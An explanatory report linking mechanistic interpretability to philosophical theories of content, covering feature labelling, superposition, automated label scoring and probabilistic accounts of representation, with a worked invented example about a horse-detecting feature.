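# Which cause does a neural network feature represent? Labels, superposition and theories of content

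## One feature, many causes: the question and its terms

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network produces its output. Much of the work consists of finding units inside the network and giving them short labels, such as "horse" or "French text". Researchers usually choose a label by looking at the inputs that make the unit active. But to label a unit "horse" is to claim that it represents horses, which doesn't follow from its being active when horses are present. Horses have manes and a certain outline, and they often appear with riders or in fields, so the unit might be responding to any of these instead. Philosophers of mind have argued since at least the late 1960s about the same gap between what causes a mental state and what the state is about.

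In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John Wentworth and Steve Petersen (2025) use an old philosophical example to present the problem to interpretability researchers. Someone looks out of the window at night, sees a cow and mistakes it for a horse. Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, replaces the person with a denoising network, which takes a noisy image and returns a clean one. Suppose the network contains a unit that is active for horses. When the network receives an image of a cow at night, the unit activates and the network cleans up the image as though it showed a horse.

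Two descriptions fit this equally well. The unit may represent horses and be wrong in this case. Or it may represent "horse or cow at night", in which case it is right, because the picture does show a horse or a cow at night. A longer record of when the unit is active won't settle the matter by itself, since both descriptions would fit that record too. Petersen, a philosopher, makes the same point about the "Halle Berry" neurons that some researchers claim to have found. If such a neuron also responds to a Halle Berry impersonator, we would like to call that response a mistake, but "Halle Berry or an impersonator" describes the neuron's behaviour at least as well.

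The choice affects how interpretability researchers work in practice. Wentworth and Petersen point out that someone searching for a unit that is active if and only if a horse is present could miss the real horse unit, because it sometimes errs. Or they could find it, see that it also responds to cows, and conclude that it stands for a jumble of unrelated things.

Petersen argues that people who call the network obviously wrong about the cow are applying a standard of their own. When an image classifier labels a raccoon "cat", it makes an error relative to what its builders wanted, much as a false sentence in an encyclopedia is false by its readers' standards. Philosophers have wanted a more demanding kind of error, which they call misrepresentation. A state misrepresents when it is active but the thing it represents is absent, which makes it wrong by its own standard. Deciding whether the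 horse unit misrepresents therefore requires first saying what it represents.

### Features and what they represent

For every input, each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, the layer's activations. In a language model, each layer computes one list for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. A list of a thousand numbers can also be the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional space, which researchers call the layer's activation space.

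The simplest hope was that each neuron, meaning a single entry in the list, would stand for one thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes what this would require of a neuron for the colour blue. The neuron would have to be strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and raising or lowering its activity would have to push the network's output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons fail this test because they are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things. So researchers turned to directions in activation space, each of which combines many neurons in fixed proportions. A direction's activity on an input is the sum of the neurons' activations, each multiplied by that neuron's share in the direction.

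In what follows, "feature" always means a direction of this kind, treated as one unit inside the network. The literature uses the word more loosely, and Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected examples from two founding papers of the field. In their 2020 paper on circuits, Olah and colleagues wrote that "Features are connected by weights", which puts features inside the network, but they also described neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", where the features are properties of the dog. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, mostly used the word for properties of the input. They wrote of neurons that respond to "a specific visual feature, such as the color red", but elsewhere counted curve detectors, which are parts of a network, as features too. They acknowledged the difficulty and considered three working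 definitions. They leaned towards one on which a feature is a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, but warned against settling on any definition too early.

Later surveys haven't converged on a definition. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as "a human-interpretable input property that is encoded in LM activations", so the word "dog" has features such as "pet" and "has four legs". Barez and colleagues define it as "a geometric structure in the model's activation space". Even people who agree that features are internal use the word for neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes this to a genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

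Philosophers' standard remedy is to distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, and the content is the object, property or condition it represents. On a map, the lines on the paper are the vehicle and the territory is the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends this distinction to the field. A feature, as this report uses the word, is a candidate vehicle, and a label is a researcher's claim about its content.

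The distinction between vehicle and content matters because evidence about one can be mistaken for evidence about the other. A research team may show beyond doubt that a certain direction exists, that it is stably active and that the network's output depends on it. These findings concern the vehicle and leave open whether the direction represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things, to use one of Williams's examples. Williams and colleagues ask whether the feature's relation to its inputs, to the network's outputs, to the training examples or to other features would settle the matter. Theories of content differ mainly in their answers to this question.

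### Superposition

Many causes go with one feature partly because of correlations in the data and partly because of how networks store features. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to each other, but a network can store more features than a layer has dimensions if it lets their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a very small network that had to compress five input properties of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct all five. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of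 a regular pentagon. Rarer properties occur together less often, so storing them in overlapping directions causes less reconstruction error.

The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. Let each direction have length one, and let the layer's state be the sum of the directions of whatever is present, each scaled by its strength *x*. Reading off feature *i* then gives

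reading of *i* = *xᵢ* + Σ *xⱼ* cos(angle between *i* and *j*), summed over all the other features *j*.

The sum on the right is interference, the part of a feature's reading that comes from other features. If only a neighbour of feature *i* is present, at strength 1, the reading of feature *i* should be 0 but is cos 72° = 0.31. If only its two neighbours are present, each at strength 1, the reading rises to 0.62. The two features on the far side of the pentagon, 144 degrees away, each lower the reading by 0.81 when present at the same strength.

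A network can filter out part of this interference. The usual filter, a ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero, which removes the far-side interference when it occurs alone. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading before the filter also removes the leak from a single neighbour, but it lowers a true reading from 1 to 0.69. Two neighbours present together still produce a reading of 0.31. If all five properties are present and equally strong, the five directions cancel out, leaving the layer in the same state as when none is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the same collision for three directions in a plane and notes that no decoding method can tell the two situations apart.

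Real layers have far more than two dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. A single leak can therefore be much smaller than 0.31, but leaks can come from many more features. A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles to each other, both at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Each neuron responds to both features, but a reading along either feature picks up nothing from the other.

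Researchers do not know in advance which directions a trained network uses, so they estimate them, often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network trained to approximate each of the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then inspect the directions in the dictionary one at a time and label each one.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a case of off-label activity in its title: a feature labelled "coffee" is active on coffins. The two words share their first four letters, so the feature might represent coffee and misfire, represent the letters, or pick up interference from another direction. We can't tell which from the title alone, and a list of the texts on which the feature is active might not settle it either.

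### Disjunction and distality

In the horse example, a chain of causes connects the animal to the feature. The animal reflects light, the light leaves a horse-like outline in the image, and the outline activates the feature. Each link is a cause of the feature's activity, so each is a candidate for its content. Philosophers call causes near the feature, such as the outline, "proximal" and causes further back, such as the animal, "distal".

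Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, use a diagram to separate two questions about such a chain. Their example is a perceptual belief caused by dogs, but also by foxes at a distance. They draw the chain in a row, with arrows for causation leading from a distal cause to the cause of interest, X, then to a proximal cause, and finally to the mental state. Above X they write "X or Y", and the arrow from X up to it stands for logical entailment, since if X is true, "X or Y" must also be true.

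The disjunction problem concerns the vertical arrow. The problem is to explain why a state means "horse" and not "horse or cow at night", when both animals activate it. Whenever a horse is in the picture, so is a horse-or-cow-at-night, so the feature can't respond to one and ignore the other. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher most closely associated with the problem, asked that a causal theory of content allow both for states with an either-or content, which are true in both cases, and for states with a plain content such as "horse", which are false when the wrong thing activates them. If a theory puts every state in the first group, it can't count any of them as errors.

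Petersen suggests that any theory based on causes and information will do that, but Roche and Sober find that some purely probabilistic theories can assign the content X rather than "X or Y".

The distality problem is to explain why a state represents a thing in the world and not an earlier or later link in the causal chain. Here the candidates are not logically connected, and they occur one after another. Landau and Keren (2026), who raise both problems for machine-learning researchers in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, mention the pattern of reflected light and the image on the retina as rivals to the dog itself. A proximal cause often screens off the distal one. Once we know that the outline is there, learning that a horse produced it doesn't change how likely the feature is to be active. By that measure the outline is the better candidate for what the feature represents, and a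 theory that always relied on it would imply that no perceptual state is about an animal.

The two problems also interact. One could remove "or cow at night" by saying that the feature represents the outline, which is a single, undivided property. But then the feature is correct when it responds to any cow that shows the outline, so there is again no error. Roche and Sober call the demand that one theory handle both problems "the hard problem".

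In an invented example, a network processes 10,000 scenes, none of which contains both a horse and a cow at night. Some of the scenes contain a horse-like outline, and one of the network's features responds to it.

| What the scene shows | Scenes | With a horse-like outline | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Cow at night | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Anything else | 8,800 | 88 | 8,712 |
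| All scenes | 10,000 | 1,108 | 8,892 |
| *Feature active in* | | *95% of these* | *1% of these* |

The rates in the bottom row are the same for every animal, so the animal affects the feature only through the outline. A horse whose outline is hidden behind a hedge activates the feature no more often than an empty field does. The 1 per cent covers every other cause of activation, including leaks from overlapping directions.

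A researcher looking through the scenes that activate this feature would mostly see horses and probably label it "horse". There are at least three serious candidates for what the feature represents: horses (1,000), horses or cows at night (1,200), and the outline (1,108). Philosophers and interpretability researchers have proposed four kinds of answer.

On probabilistic theories, a feature represents the cause it tracks best, though these theories disagree about which probability measures tracking. On teleosemantic theories, it represents what training selected it to respond to, even if it sometimes responds to other things. On another approach, its content is whichever cause explains why the later layers' use of the feature tends to succeed. There may also be no single right cause, because the facts leave several contents equally good, or because a feature can have more than one content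 or have a content to a degree.

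## Labelling a feature by what activates it

Researchers can defend labelling features by the inputs that activate them, without deciding what the features represent, if they treat each label as a prediction. Labelling a feature "horse" means predicting that it will be active on pictures with horses and inactive on pictures without them. Anyone can test this on pictures that weren't used to choose the label. If the feature also responds to cows at night, the prediction is wrong for those pictures, and a better label would mention the cows.

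Bricken, Templeton and colleagues asked for this kind of description in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), where they applied SAEs to a small language model. They wanted researchers to be able to say which inputs activate a feature, and they wanted the description to hold on a diverse dataset, including artificial or unusual examples written to test it. They also wanted it to agree with the feature's effects on later layers. They stayed agnostic about whether networks are in some deep sense made of features or whether features are just a convenient way to describe networks.

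In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) state the position more precisely, saying that a label should work as a binary classifier, a rule that sorts texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. SAE features are inactive on almost all text, so a rule that correctly predicts whether a feature activates, and only guesses the average strength when it does, captures most of the variation in the feature's activity.

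### From activations to a label

Nobody can read through the activations of millions of features, so researchers use language models to label them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They showed GPT-4 some texts and a neuron's activity on each token, and asked it for a short description of the neuron. OpenAI released the labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller language model. One label, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, is "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

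Paulo and colleagues adapted the method to SAE features. They ran a language model over ten million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they picked 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which the feature was active, and labelled each with the activation's strength. They then had Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, write a short description of what the snippets had in common. At their prices, labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

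The label depends on which 40 snippets are chosen. The snippets that activate the feature most strongly may be unlike the rest, so Paulo and colleagues also tried drawing snippets at random from all those that activated the feature, or dividing the activations into ten bands by strength and drawing from every band.

### Scoring the label

A label needs a test on text that the labelling model hasn't seen. In the simulation scoring of Bills and colleagues, a language model reads only the label and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activity. Suppose a neuron's activity over four tokens is 0, 0, 8, 0. A prediction of 0, 0, 5, 0 scores 1, the maximum, because correlation ignores scale, while 0, 5, 0, 0 scores −0.33 because it puts the activity one token too early.

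OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of its labels scored poorly, and the method did worse on larger models. Simulation is also expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features token by token would cost $18,700 with Llama, compared with $588 for a simpler test they call detection.

In detection, a language model reads the label and a handful of snippets, and says for each snippet whether the label fits it. With equal numbers of active and silent snippets, the accuracy is

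score = ½ × (share of active snippets that the label fits + share of silent snippets that it doesn't fit).

If a label fits 80 of 100 snippets that activate the feature and 10 of 100 that don't, its score is ½ × (0.80 + 0.90) = 0.85. A label that fits every snippet or none scores 0.50.

Fuzzing applies the same test to individual tokens. The scoring model receives snippets with certain words marked and predicts whether a feature with the given label would activate on those words. For a label about positions in American football, marking "tight end" would be correct, while marking "about" in a sentence about coaches would be wrong. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings among the tests that Paulo and colleagues compared, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

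Their median scores for Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, were as follows.

| Unit and label | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature, random label | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Feature of an untrained SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Neuron (from the 32 most active on a token) | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| SAE feature, label by Llama | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| SAE feature, label by a person | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Labels from a language model were about as good as labels from people, though neither set was very accurate. Some features may score badly because they are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one with a detection score of only 0.6 that makes the model produce words related to reputation.

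Disagreement between the tests can also show where a label falls short. One label, roughly "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It identified the right kind of verb but was too vague about the contexts in which the feature responds to such verbs.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used another language model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade how well labels fit the texts that activate a feature. The grades ran from 0, for a label irrelevant to the text, to 3, for one that cleanly identifies the text. This tests whether a text discusses the Golden Gate Bridge when it activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, but doesn't measure how often texts discuss the bridge without activating the feature.

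The basic procedure has changed little since. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) writes labels in a structured language instead of free English, but still uses a detection test with 50 activating and 50 random snippets for each label. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) has GPT-4o-mini label a neuron from its strongest activations and then sort 20 new examples, ten that activate the neuron and ten that don't. Over 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy was 0.866 for a network that allows only a few neurons to be active at once, 0.667 for an ordinary network of the same width, and 0.565 for a smaller ordinary one.

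Other methods describe activations in words without collecting texts. Paulo and colleagues describe one from Kharlapenko and colleagues (2024), in which the researcher prompts a language model to explain the meaning of a placeholder word and inserts the feature into the model's activations at that word. The model then continues with text related to the feature. Paulo and colleagues say the technique may take less compute but report no accuracy for it. The resulting description depends on what the later layers do with the inserted direction, so it is a different kind of evidence from a list of activating texts.

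### Labels that the score can't separate

We can score the invented horse feature from the last section by hand. At the rates given there, it is active in about 1,142 of the 10,000 scenes. Suppose the scorer can always tell whether a label fits a scene.

| Label | Fits, among active scenes | Doesn't fit, among silent scenes | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 75% | 98% | 0.87 |
| Horse or cow at night | 85% | 97% | 0.91 |
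| Horse-like outline | 92% | 99% | 0.96 |

If we remove the 200 scenes with cows at night, "horse" and "horse or cow at night" fit the same scenes. Both score 0.91, and adding more scenes of the same kind will not make their scores differ. Two causes can score differently only if the sample contains cases where one occurs without the other.

When the sample does contain such cases, the score favours the wider label. The feature is active in about 115 of the scenes with cows, and every one of them counts against "horse". The test cannot record that the label is right and the feature is wrong. A defender of the predictive view may accept this, since on that view only labels can be wrong. But then the view is not neutral about meaning, because it rules out misrepresentation from the start.

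Paulo and colleagues report a real case like this. When Llama was given only a feature's strongest activations, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When it was given a sample of all the activations, it added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television heroine. The longer label scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, against 0.80 and 0.74 for the shorter one, so the feature clearly responds to "Buffy". Perhaps it represents buffers and misfires on similar spellings, as the "coffee" feature may do on coffins, or perhaps it represents the letters. We would expect the longer label to score higher in either case.

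The example also shows that the strongest activations can give an incomplete picture of a feature. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that labels scored significantly lower on randomly chosen text than on the usual mixture of random text and top activations, although SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives. Wider sampling helps somewhat. In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, drawing examples from all ten bands of activation strength raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.77 and the median detection score from 0.72 to 0.74.

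Sampling from all the activations can also make a label worse. For another feature, Llama produced a label about food and leftovers from the top activations, and it scored 0.89 on both tests. Llama's label from a sample of all the activations was a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54. The weaker activations may have been interference, or they may have followed a pattern that Llama did not detect.

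Most SAE features are active on less than 0.1 per cent of the text, so a random snippet on which a feature is inactive will usually have nothing to do with the feature's label. Suppose a feature responds to the word "bank" only when the text is about finance. The labels "the word 'bank'" and "'bank' in the financial sense" would score almost the same, because hardly any of the random inactive snippets would mention a river bank. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random inactive examples can't show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in certain contexts.

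Using equal numbers of active and silent snippets also makes broad labels look better than they are. Suppose a feature is active in one snippet out of a thousand, and its label fits 90 per cent of the active snippets and 5 per cent of the silent ones. The score is 0.925. In a million ordinary snippets, the label would fit 900 active ones and 49,950 silent ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of the snippets that fit the label would activate the feature.

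A stricter test is to treat the label as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. Huang, Geiger and colleagues applied this test to Bills and colleagues' labels for GPT-2 neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They found high error rates even among the highest-confidence labels.

### One unit, several corpora

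Different causes can coincide in different texts, so a feature's label can depend on which text one examines. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) warned of this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, before researchers used GPT-4 for labelling. They found that a neuron in BERT, an early language model, can seem to represent one simple concept when its activity follows something much more complicated. The same happens with directions that combine several neurons, so moving from neurons to features doesn't by itself remove the illusion.

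Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activations and to the fact that common corpora cover only narrow slices of the possible English sentences. If similar sentences lie close together, for instance, the sentences furthest along almost any direction will tend to resemble each other. Someone who looks at only one corpus could therefore see a clear pattern and have no reason to doubt it.

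The choice of corpus still matters for SAE features. Paulo and colleagues found that 15 per cent of a large SAE's features were never active in a sample of general web text, compared with only 1 per cent in the Pile, a dataset closer to the text the SAE was trained on.

The most systematic test comes from van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They scored features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied the corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels. To measure reliability they used the intraclass correlation:

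ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within the same feature across conditions).

A value near 1 means that some features reliably score better than others, whatever the conditions. By their convention, anything below 0.5 is poor.

| Detection score, ICC when researchers vary | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
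| Model that writes the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Detection was the most stable of the four scores they tested. For simulation, the values were close to zero both across corpora and across random draws on Pythia. This instability doesn't show in the averages. Pythia's mean detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora, even though individual features moved up and down the ranking. With a fresh draw from the same corpus, the ten features with the best detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance, or less.

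Some variation between corpora is harmless. A feature for programming syntax should score differently on Wikipedia and on GitHub, and a label that includes "in computer code" can allow for that. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor reliability even between the Pile and C4, another corpus of general web text, where specialised features are an unlikely explanation. The labels' wording stayed similar while their scores changed, so the results cast more doubt on the evidence for any single label than on its wording. The researchers don't claim to have tested whether a high score means that a label is correct.

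### High scores without training

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether networks that have learned nothing would also get good labels. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some were trained, some were still in their initial random state, and some had their trained weights replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on each network and scored labels for 100 features from each SAE.

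In the control, each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, so no word was represented consistently in the network. The control scored near chance. The random networks scored much closer to the trained networks than to the control, and for the largest model their fuzzing scores overlapped with the trained network's.

Random weights don't destroy information about which word the network has received. In the untrained and randomised networks, "papers" enters as the same vector every time and the weights transform it in the same way, so an SAE can still find a direction for it. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model. If the input is **x** = *D***z** plus noise, where **z** is a sparse list of properties and *D* holds their directions, then multiplying by any weight matrix *W* gives (*WD*)**z** plus noise, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse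 list. They leave open whether random networks only preserve this structure or also add to it.

One of their examples comes from layer 12 of the largest model before it was trained. The feature's strongest activations are all on the word "trainers", which means tennis coaches in one text, machines for practising tasks in another and running shoes in a third. The automatic label begins with nouns for people who train others. That label would look reasonable to someone who saw only the texts in which the word meant "coaches".

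Heap and colleagues measured the difference between features for single words and more abstract ones by calculating the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens. The entropy is zero if a feature is active on only one token, and three bits if its activity is spread evenly over eight. In trained networks, the entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and high label scores. Features in random networks tended to activate on only one or a few tokens. The average label score didn't reflect this difference between trained and random networks.

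Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained networks, and the gap between trained and random networks was wider for their smaller models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores distinguished trained one-layer networks well from random ones.

A defender of the predictive view can also reply that the label "the word 'papers'" deserves its high score because it accurately predicts when a feature in a random network is active. That seems right, but it means that a feature can be predictable even when the network has not learned to use its direction for anything. On theories that tie content to training or to use, that direction need not represent papers.

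### Looking for counterexamples

The best reply to these problems is to choose examples deliberately instead of relying on whatever text the corpus happens to contain. OpenAI reported better scores when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to a label and then revised the label based on how the neuron responded to them. Paulo and colleagues suggest choosing non-activating examples from text that activates features with similar directions, which would be much closer to the label than random text. For the feature that responds to "bank", this might supply the missing examples about river banks.

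The method is very effective for the horse feature. A researcher could build a test from 50 horses hidden behind hedges and 50 horse-like outlines made by something other than a horse or a cow. The feature will be active for 1 per cent of the hidden horses and 95 per cent of the outlines. The labels "horse" and "horse or cow at night" both predict the opposite pattern, so each is right in only 3 per cent of cases. "Horse-like outline" is right in 97 per cent.

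Searching for counterexamples answers the complaint that activation-based labels can't separate causes that happen to coincide. But it favours the outline over the horse, and would favour the outline for any feature that responds to animals only through their outlines. The more thorough the search, the closer the label that best predicts the feature's activity will be to the proximal cause. Anyone who still wants to say that the feature represents horses, and sometimes misrepresents, needs a reason to prefer a label that predicts its activity less well.

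## The best-tracked cause: probabilistic theories of content

The detection test favoured "horse or cow at night" over "horse" because the wider label fits more of the scenes that activate the feature. If we instead check how many of the animals activate the feature, "horse" does better, because the feature responds to a larger share of the horses than of the horses and cows taken together.

Probabilistic theories of content measure how well a feature tracks a cause using a forward probability, a backward probability, or both. The forward probability is the probability that the feature is active given the cause, such as P(active | horse), the share of horses that activate the feature. The backward probability is the probability of the cause given that the feature is active, such as P(horse | active), the share of scenes activating the feature that contain a horse. If horses were the best-tracked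 cause by such a measure, we would have the missing reason to prefer the label "horse".

### Dretske's condition

Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, count the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of 1981 among the first to explain content by means of probabilities. On that theory, a state carries the information that a horse is present if, under the background conditions,

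P(horse | active) = 1, while P(horse) < 1.

The state has to make certain something that was uncertain before. Several things usually become certain together, since anyone who is certain that something is a horse is also certain that it is an animal. Roche and Sober explain that Dretske therefore also required, roughly, that the content be the most specific of these.

This condition makes error impossible, because if the feature is ever active without a horse, P(horse | active) is below 1 and the feature never carried the information "horse". The horse feature fails the condition for every candidate we have considered, since even the outline is present in only 92 per cent of the active scenes. Artiga and Sebastián add that outside textbooks it is very hard to find two states where one makes the other certain.

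Dretske knew about the problem and tried to solve it with a learning period. The probabilities have to be 1 while the animal is learning, and this fixes the state's content. Afterwards the state can be active without its cause, and then it is wrong. Artiga and Sebastián report wide agreement that this doesn't work, because the same difficulties return within the learning period. If a single cow at night activates the feature during learning, the feature can't represent "horse". If it responds only to horses in plain view, their outlines are as certain as the horses, so the probabilities don't determine which of the two it represents.

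Sebastián and Artiga argue in *Information and Metacognition* that any lower standard would seem arbitrary, and Roche and Sober ask why anyone should set it at 0.95 rather than 0.949. For the horse feature, the choice would determine which causes qualify. At 0.9 only the outline does, at 0.8 "horse or cow at night" does too, and at 0.7 "horse" also qualifies, so no standard admits "horse" without admitting the other two.

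### Comparing causes

Later theories dropped the fixed standard and asked which cause does better than its rivals. The psychologist Marius Usher proposed one of them in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). A concept, he argued, represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, which need not include the object that caused it on a given occasion. His theory has two conditions. Feature *i* represents cause *i* if

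P(feature *i* active | cause *i*) > P(feature *i* active | any other cause), and

P(cause *i* | feature *i* active) > P(cause *i* | any other feature active).

The first condition compares causes and the second compares features. Artiga and Sebastián illustrate the second with two brain states, one for dogs and one for mammals. In a neighbourhood full of dogs, dogs might activate the mammal state more reliably than any other animal does. The mammal state still wouldn't represent dogs, because a dog is more likely to be present when the dog state is active than when the mammal state is.

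Both conditions come from a single formula. Usher measured how much a feature and a cause tell us about each other by the logarithm of

P(active | cause) ÷ P(active) = P(cause | active) ÷ P(cause).

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. When we compare several causes of one feature, P(active) is the same for all of them, so we only need to compare the forward probabilities. When we compare several features for one cause, P(cause) is the same for all of them, so we only need to compare the backward probabilities.

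A theory of this kind allows errors, even frequent ones. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher (2004) mentions a vulnerable animal that raises many false alarms. Suppose danger is present 1 per cent of the time, and the animal's alarm state is active in 90 per cent of dangerous moments and 10 per cent of safe ones. More than nine in ten alarms will be false, but the state still represents danger because it is more likely to be active in a dangerous moment than in a safe one. Usher regards such errors as a normal result of sorting things with a noisy brain, so a theory of content doesn't have to treat them as malfunctions.

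Usher also thinks that what a state represents depends on how it responds now. In an experiment he cites, Freedman and colleagues trained monkeys to sort pictures of cats and dogs and then changed the task. As Usher describes it, some neurons that had responded to cats came to respond to long-legged animals instead. He says these neurons now represent long-legged animals, whatever they responded to before.

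The second condition implies that at most one state can represent a given cause, because at most one state can make that cause most probable. Artiga and Sebastián object that brains often represent the same thing twice. Networks in the visual and the auditory cortex may both represent the path of a moving object, and some psychologists think this redundancy helps infants follow the object when it passes behind something. Similarly, if two features of a language model both seemed to represent horses, the condition would allow at most one of them to do so.

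Chris Eliasmith came to a similar theory from neuroscience. Neuroscientists readily say that a neuron represents something, so they must be assuming some account of representation. In *How Neurons Mean* (2000), Eliasmith rejects the simplest account, that a state represents whatever causes it, as far too broad, since even the dog's ancestors are among the causes of a "dog" state. He proposes that a state represents the cause with which it has the highest statistical dependence across all stimulus conditions. Artiga and Sebastián explain that he wants to take account of both the forward direction, in which a laboratory observer knows the stimulus and predicts the response, and the backward direction, in which the animal has only the response to go on. Eliasmith thinks that neuroscientists have paid too little attention to the animal's perspective.

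The philosopher Robert Rupert uses only forward probabilities. In *The Best Test Theory of Extension* (1999), he offers his theory as a solution to the disjunction problem. On his theory, a mental term refers to the natural kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. Natural kinds are, roughly, the kinds that scientists find useful, such as gold or horses.

The most recent of these theories, maxMI, comes from Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*. It says that a state represents the item with which it shares the most mutual information, among a limited set of candidates. For a cause that is present or absent and a feature that is active or silent, mutual information is

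I(cause; feature) = Σ P(*c*, *f*) log₂ [P(*c*, *f*) ÷ (P(*c*) P(*f*))],

summed over the four combinations. It measures, in bits, how much we learn on average about the feature from finding out whether the cause is present. Unlike Usher's formula, it also takes account of the scenes in which the cause is absent or the feature is silent.

Heemskerk gives the example of a neuron that helps people recognise faces. It might represent the distance between the eyes, the distance between the ears or the width of the mouth. Its activity is correlated with all three, so the existence of a correlation isn't enough to determine which one it represents. According to maxMI, the neuron represents whichever one it shares the most information with, and if several are tied, its content includes them all. Heemskerk adds three restrictions. Later stages of processing must be able to use differences in the neuron's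 activity, the senses must be able to detect differences in each candidate, and each candidate must be relevant to the function of the system that contains the neuron.

All four authors want a theory that makes sense of what neuroscientists do. Since Hubel and Wiesel's work in 1959, many neuroscientists have identified what a neuron in early vision represents by looking for the stimulus most likely to produce a strong response. Heemskerk argues that later techniques rest on a similar assumption, including the spike-triggered average, in which researchers show an animal random patterns and average those that came just before the neuron fired. He points out that if any correlation were enough for representation, researchers would have no reason to look for the stimulus a neuron "prefers". Interpretability researchers do something very similar when they label a feature from the texts that activate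 it most strongly.

This advantage helps only in determining which content a state has. Artiga and Sebastián object that these theories don't determine which states represent anything. Almost everything carries information about its causes, so almost everything has a best-tracked cause. The features of untrained networks, which received surprisingly good labels in the last section, have one too.

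### The horse feature

We can now calculate all three measures for the invented feature. It is active in 856 of the 1,000 scenes with a horse, so the forward probability is 0.856. The backward probabilities are the shares of active scenes that fit each label, which we have from the last section. Our uncertainty about whether the feature is active falls from 0.51 bits to 0.24 bits when we find out whether there is a horse, so the mutual information is 0.27 bits.

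| Candidate | Forward probability | Backward probability | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse-like outline | 0.950 | 0.922 | 0.41 |
| Horse | 0.856 | 0.750 | 0.27 |
| Horse or cow at night | 0.809 | 0.850 | 0.31 |

Forward probability ranks "horse" above "horse or cow at night", while the other two measures reverse that order. All three rank the outline first.

The backward probability of a disjunction can never be lower than that of its parts, because adding the cows to the description can only increase the number of active scenes it covers. Adding sheep, haystacks and fog would increase that number further.

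Forward probability behaves differently because the disjunction's value is a weighted average of the values for the two animals. The feature responds to 85.6 per cent of the 1,000 horses and 57.4 per cent of the 200 cows at night, which gives 80.9 per cent of the 1,200 animals. An average can't be higher than the highest value in it, so the better-tracked animal always scores at least as high as the disjunction.

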